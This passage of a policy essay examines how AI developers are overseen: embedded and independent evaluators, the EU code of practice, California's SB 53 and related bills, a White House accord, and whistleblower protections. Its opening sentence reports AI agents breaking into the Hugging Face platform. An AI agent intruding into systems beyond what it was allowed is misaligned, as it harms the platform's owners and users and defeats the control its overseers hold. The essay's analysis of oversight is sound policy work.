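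Evaluators also have limited time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the three outside researchers who investigated spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. An independent evaluator who sees only a small part of the evidence may still have to rely on the company's staff to explain the rest.

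Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A regulator employs those examiners and can compel the bank to cooperate. Even so, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that bank supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Evaluators who share an office with a developer for years could form similar loyalties, so they may need to rotate between companies even if those companies never pay them.

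### What the rules require of assessors

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code promise that both their own staff and qualified, independent external evaluators will test any model that could cause large-scale harm. But a developer can go without external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

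The code leaves in place the basic problem that the Gujarat experiment removed. The developer appoints the evaluators, so it can choose the qualified one it expects to be most lenient.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The law does not require an independent audit, but a developer that breaks a public commitment can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

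AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public have a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would make it easier to identify auditors with a bad record. But Gujarat's auditors also needed official certificates, and under the ordinary system they falsely reported almost three in ten of their readings as compliant.

SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, taking into account their independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could withdraw the designation if that independence was later compromised. Developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits. This would give a public official power over who may certify models. But developers that could choose among several certifiers might still pick the most lenient one, and the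 legal protection would give them more reason to do so.

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. It is voluntary, and each company can choose its own partner. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

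Of these arrangements, only SB 813 would give a public official a say in who assesses a developer, and the developer would still make the final choice. A closer copy of the Gujarat system would have a public body charge every large developer a fee, assign evaluators from an approved list, and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. Assignments could not be very random at first because there are so few evaluators, but developers could no longer reward a favourable report with another contract.

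### A way around an affiliated overseer

A whistleblower can take a concern past a safety officer who might bury it. Employees have often exposed wrongdoing that official monitors missed. In a 2010 study of fraud at large US companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees brought 17% of cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. But in 82% of the cases where the employee was named, they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

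SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. If the developer punishes them for reporting, they can sue and recover their legal fees.

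Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the whistleblower on the investigation every month and brief officers and directors on reports at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person must not receive it.

This last rule deals directly with conflicts of interest, but only those of the accused. If a tester accuses the chief executive, the company must keep the report from him, but the rule does not cover a close friend of his who runs the safety framework. The quarterly briefings may also come too late for a launch that is two weeks away. A developer could fix both problems by sending serious reports immediately to a director with no tie to the accused.

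The tester in the story of the 46% score might struggle to qualify for protection. On the evidence it has, the company has not broken its framework, and her doubts about the test may not amount to a specific and substantial danger. Many harmful omissions in safety work could look like this. An engineer on a product team who learned of the problem might not qualify at all, because managing safety risks is not her job.

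SB 53 also does not list embedded evaluators among the people to whom staff may safely report. An employee who takes a concern to METR or Apollo Research has to rely for protection on the company's agreement with the evaluator, or on some other law. Legislators could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list and requiring them to keep trade secrets confidential.

Protection from punishment doesn't reward monitors for reporting, and the earlier calculation of their incentives called for both. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards probably matter. Employees revealed 41% of frauds in health care, where US law often lets whistleblowers claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. But a safety whistleblower may save lives without recovering any money to share.

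A stock market listing is a partial substitute, because the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. An employee at a listed developer such as Anthropic could qualify if the company had misled investors about a serious safety problem. But the program doesn't cover a company that takes a reckless risk without misleading its investors.

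### Do any rules reach internal appointments?

The EU code comes closest. It calls on developers to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and to give staff who assess or reduce the most serious risks enough independence to judge them without bias. It also calls for someone, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board or another independent body assurance about the company's risk management. Under the code, a signatory would have trouble defending a decision to let its chief executive set the pay of a head of safety who was once his business partner.

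Still, the code does not require developers to disclose friendships, bar relatives from safety posts or get directors' consent before dismissing a safety lead. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the internal governance it uses to implement its framework, but lets the developer choose who does the work. The Associated Press reported that the White House accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, but the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that ignores these commitments.

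A law could require each large developer to give a regulator, in confidence, the conflict register entry for its head of safety. Outside evaluators could receive the same information when they arrive, so they would know whose account of a test to check first. A broader law that listed forbidden friendships would be intrusive and hard to enforce.
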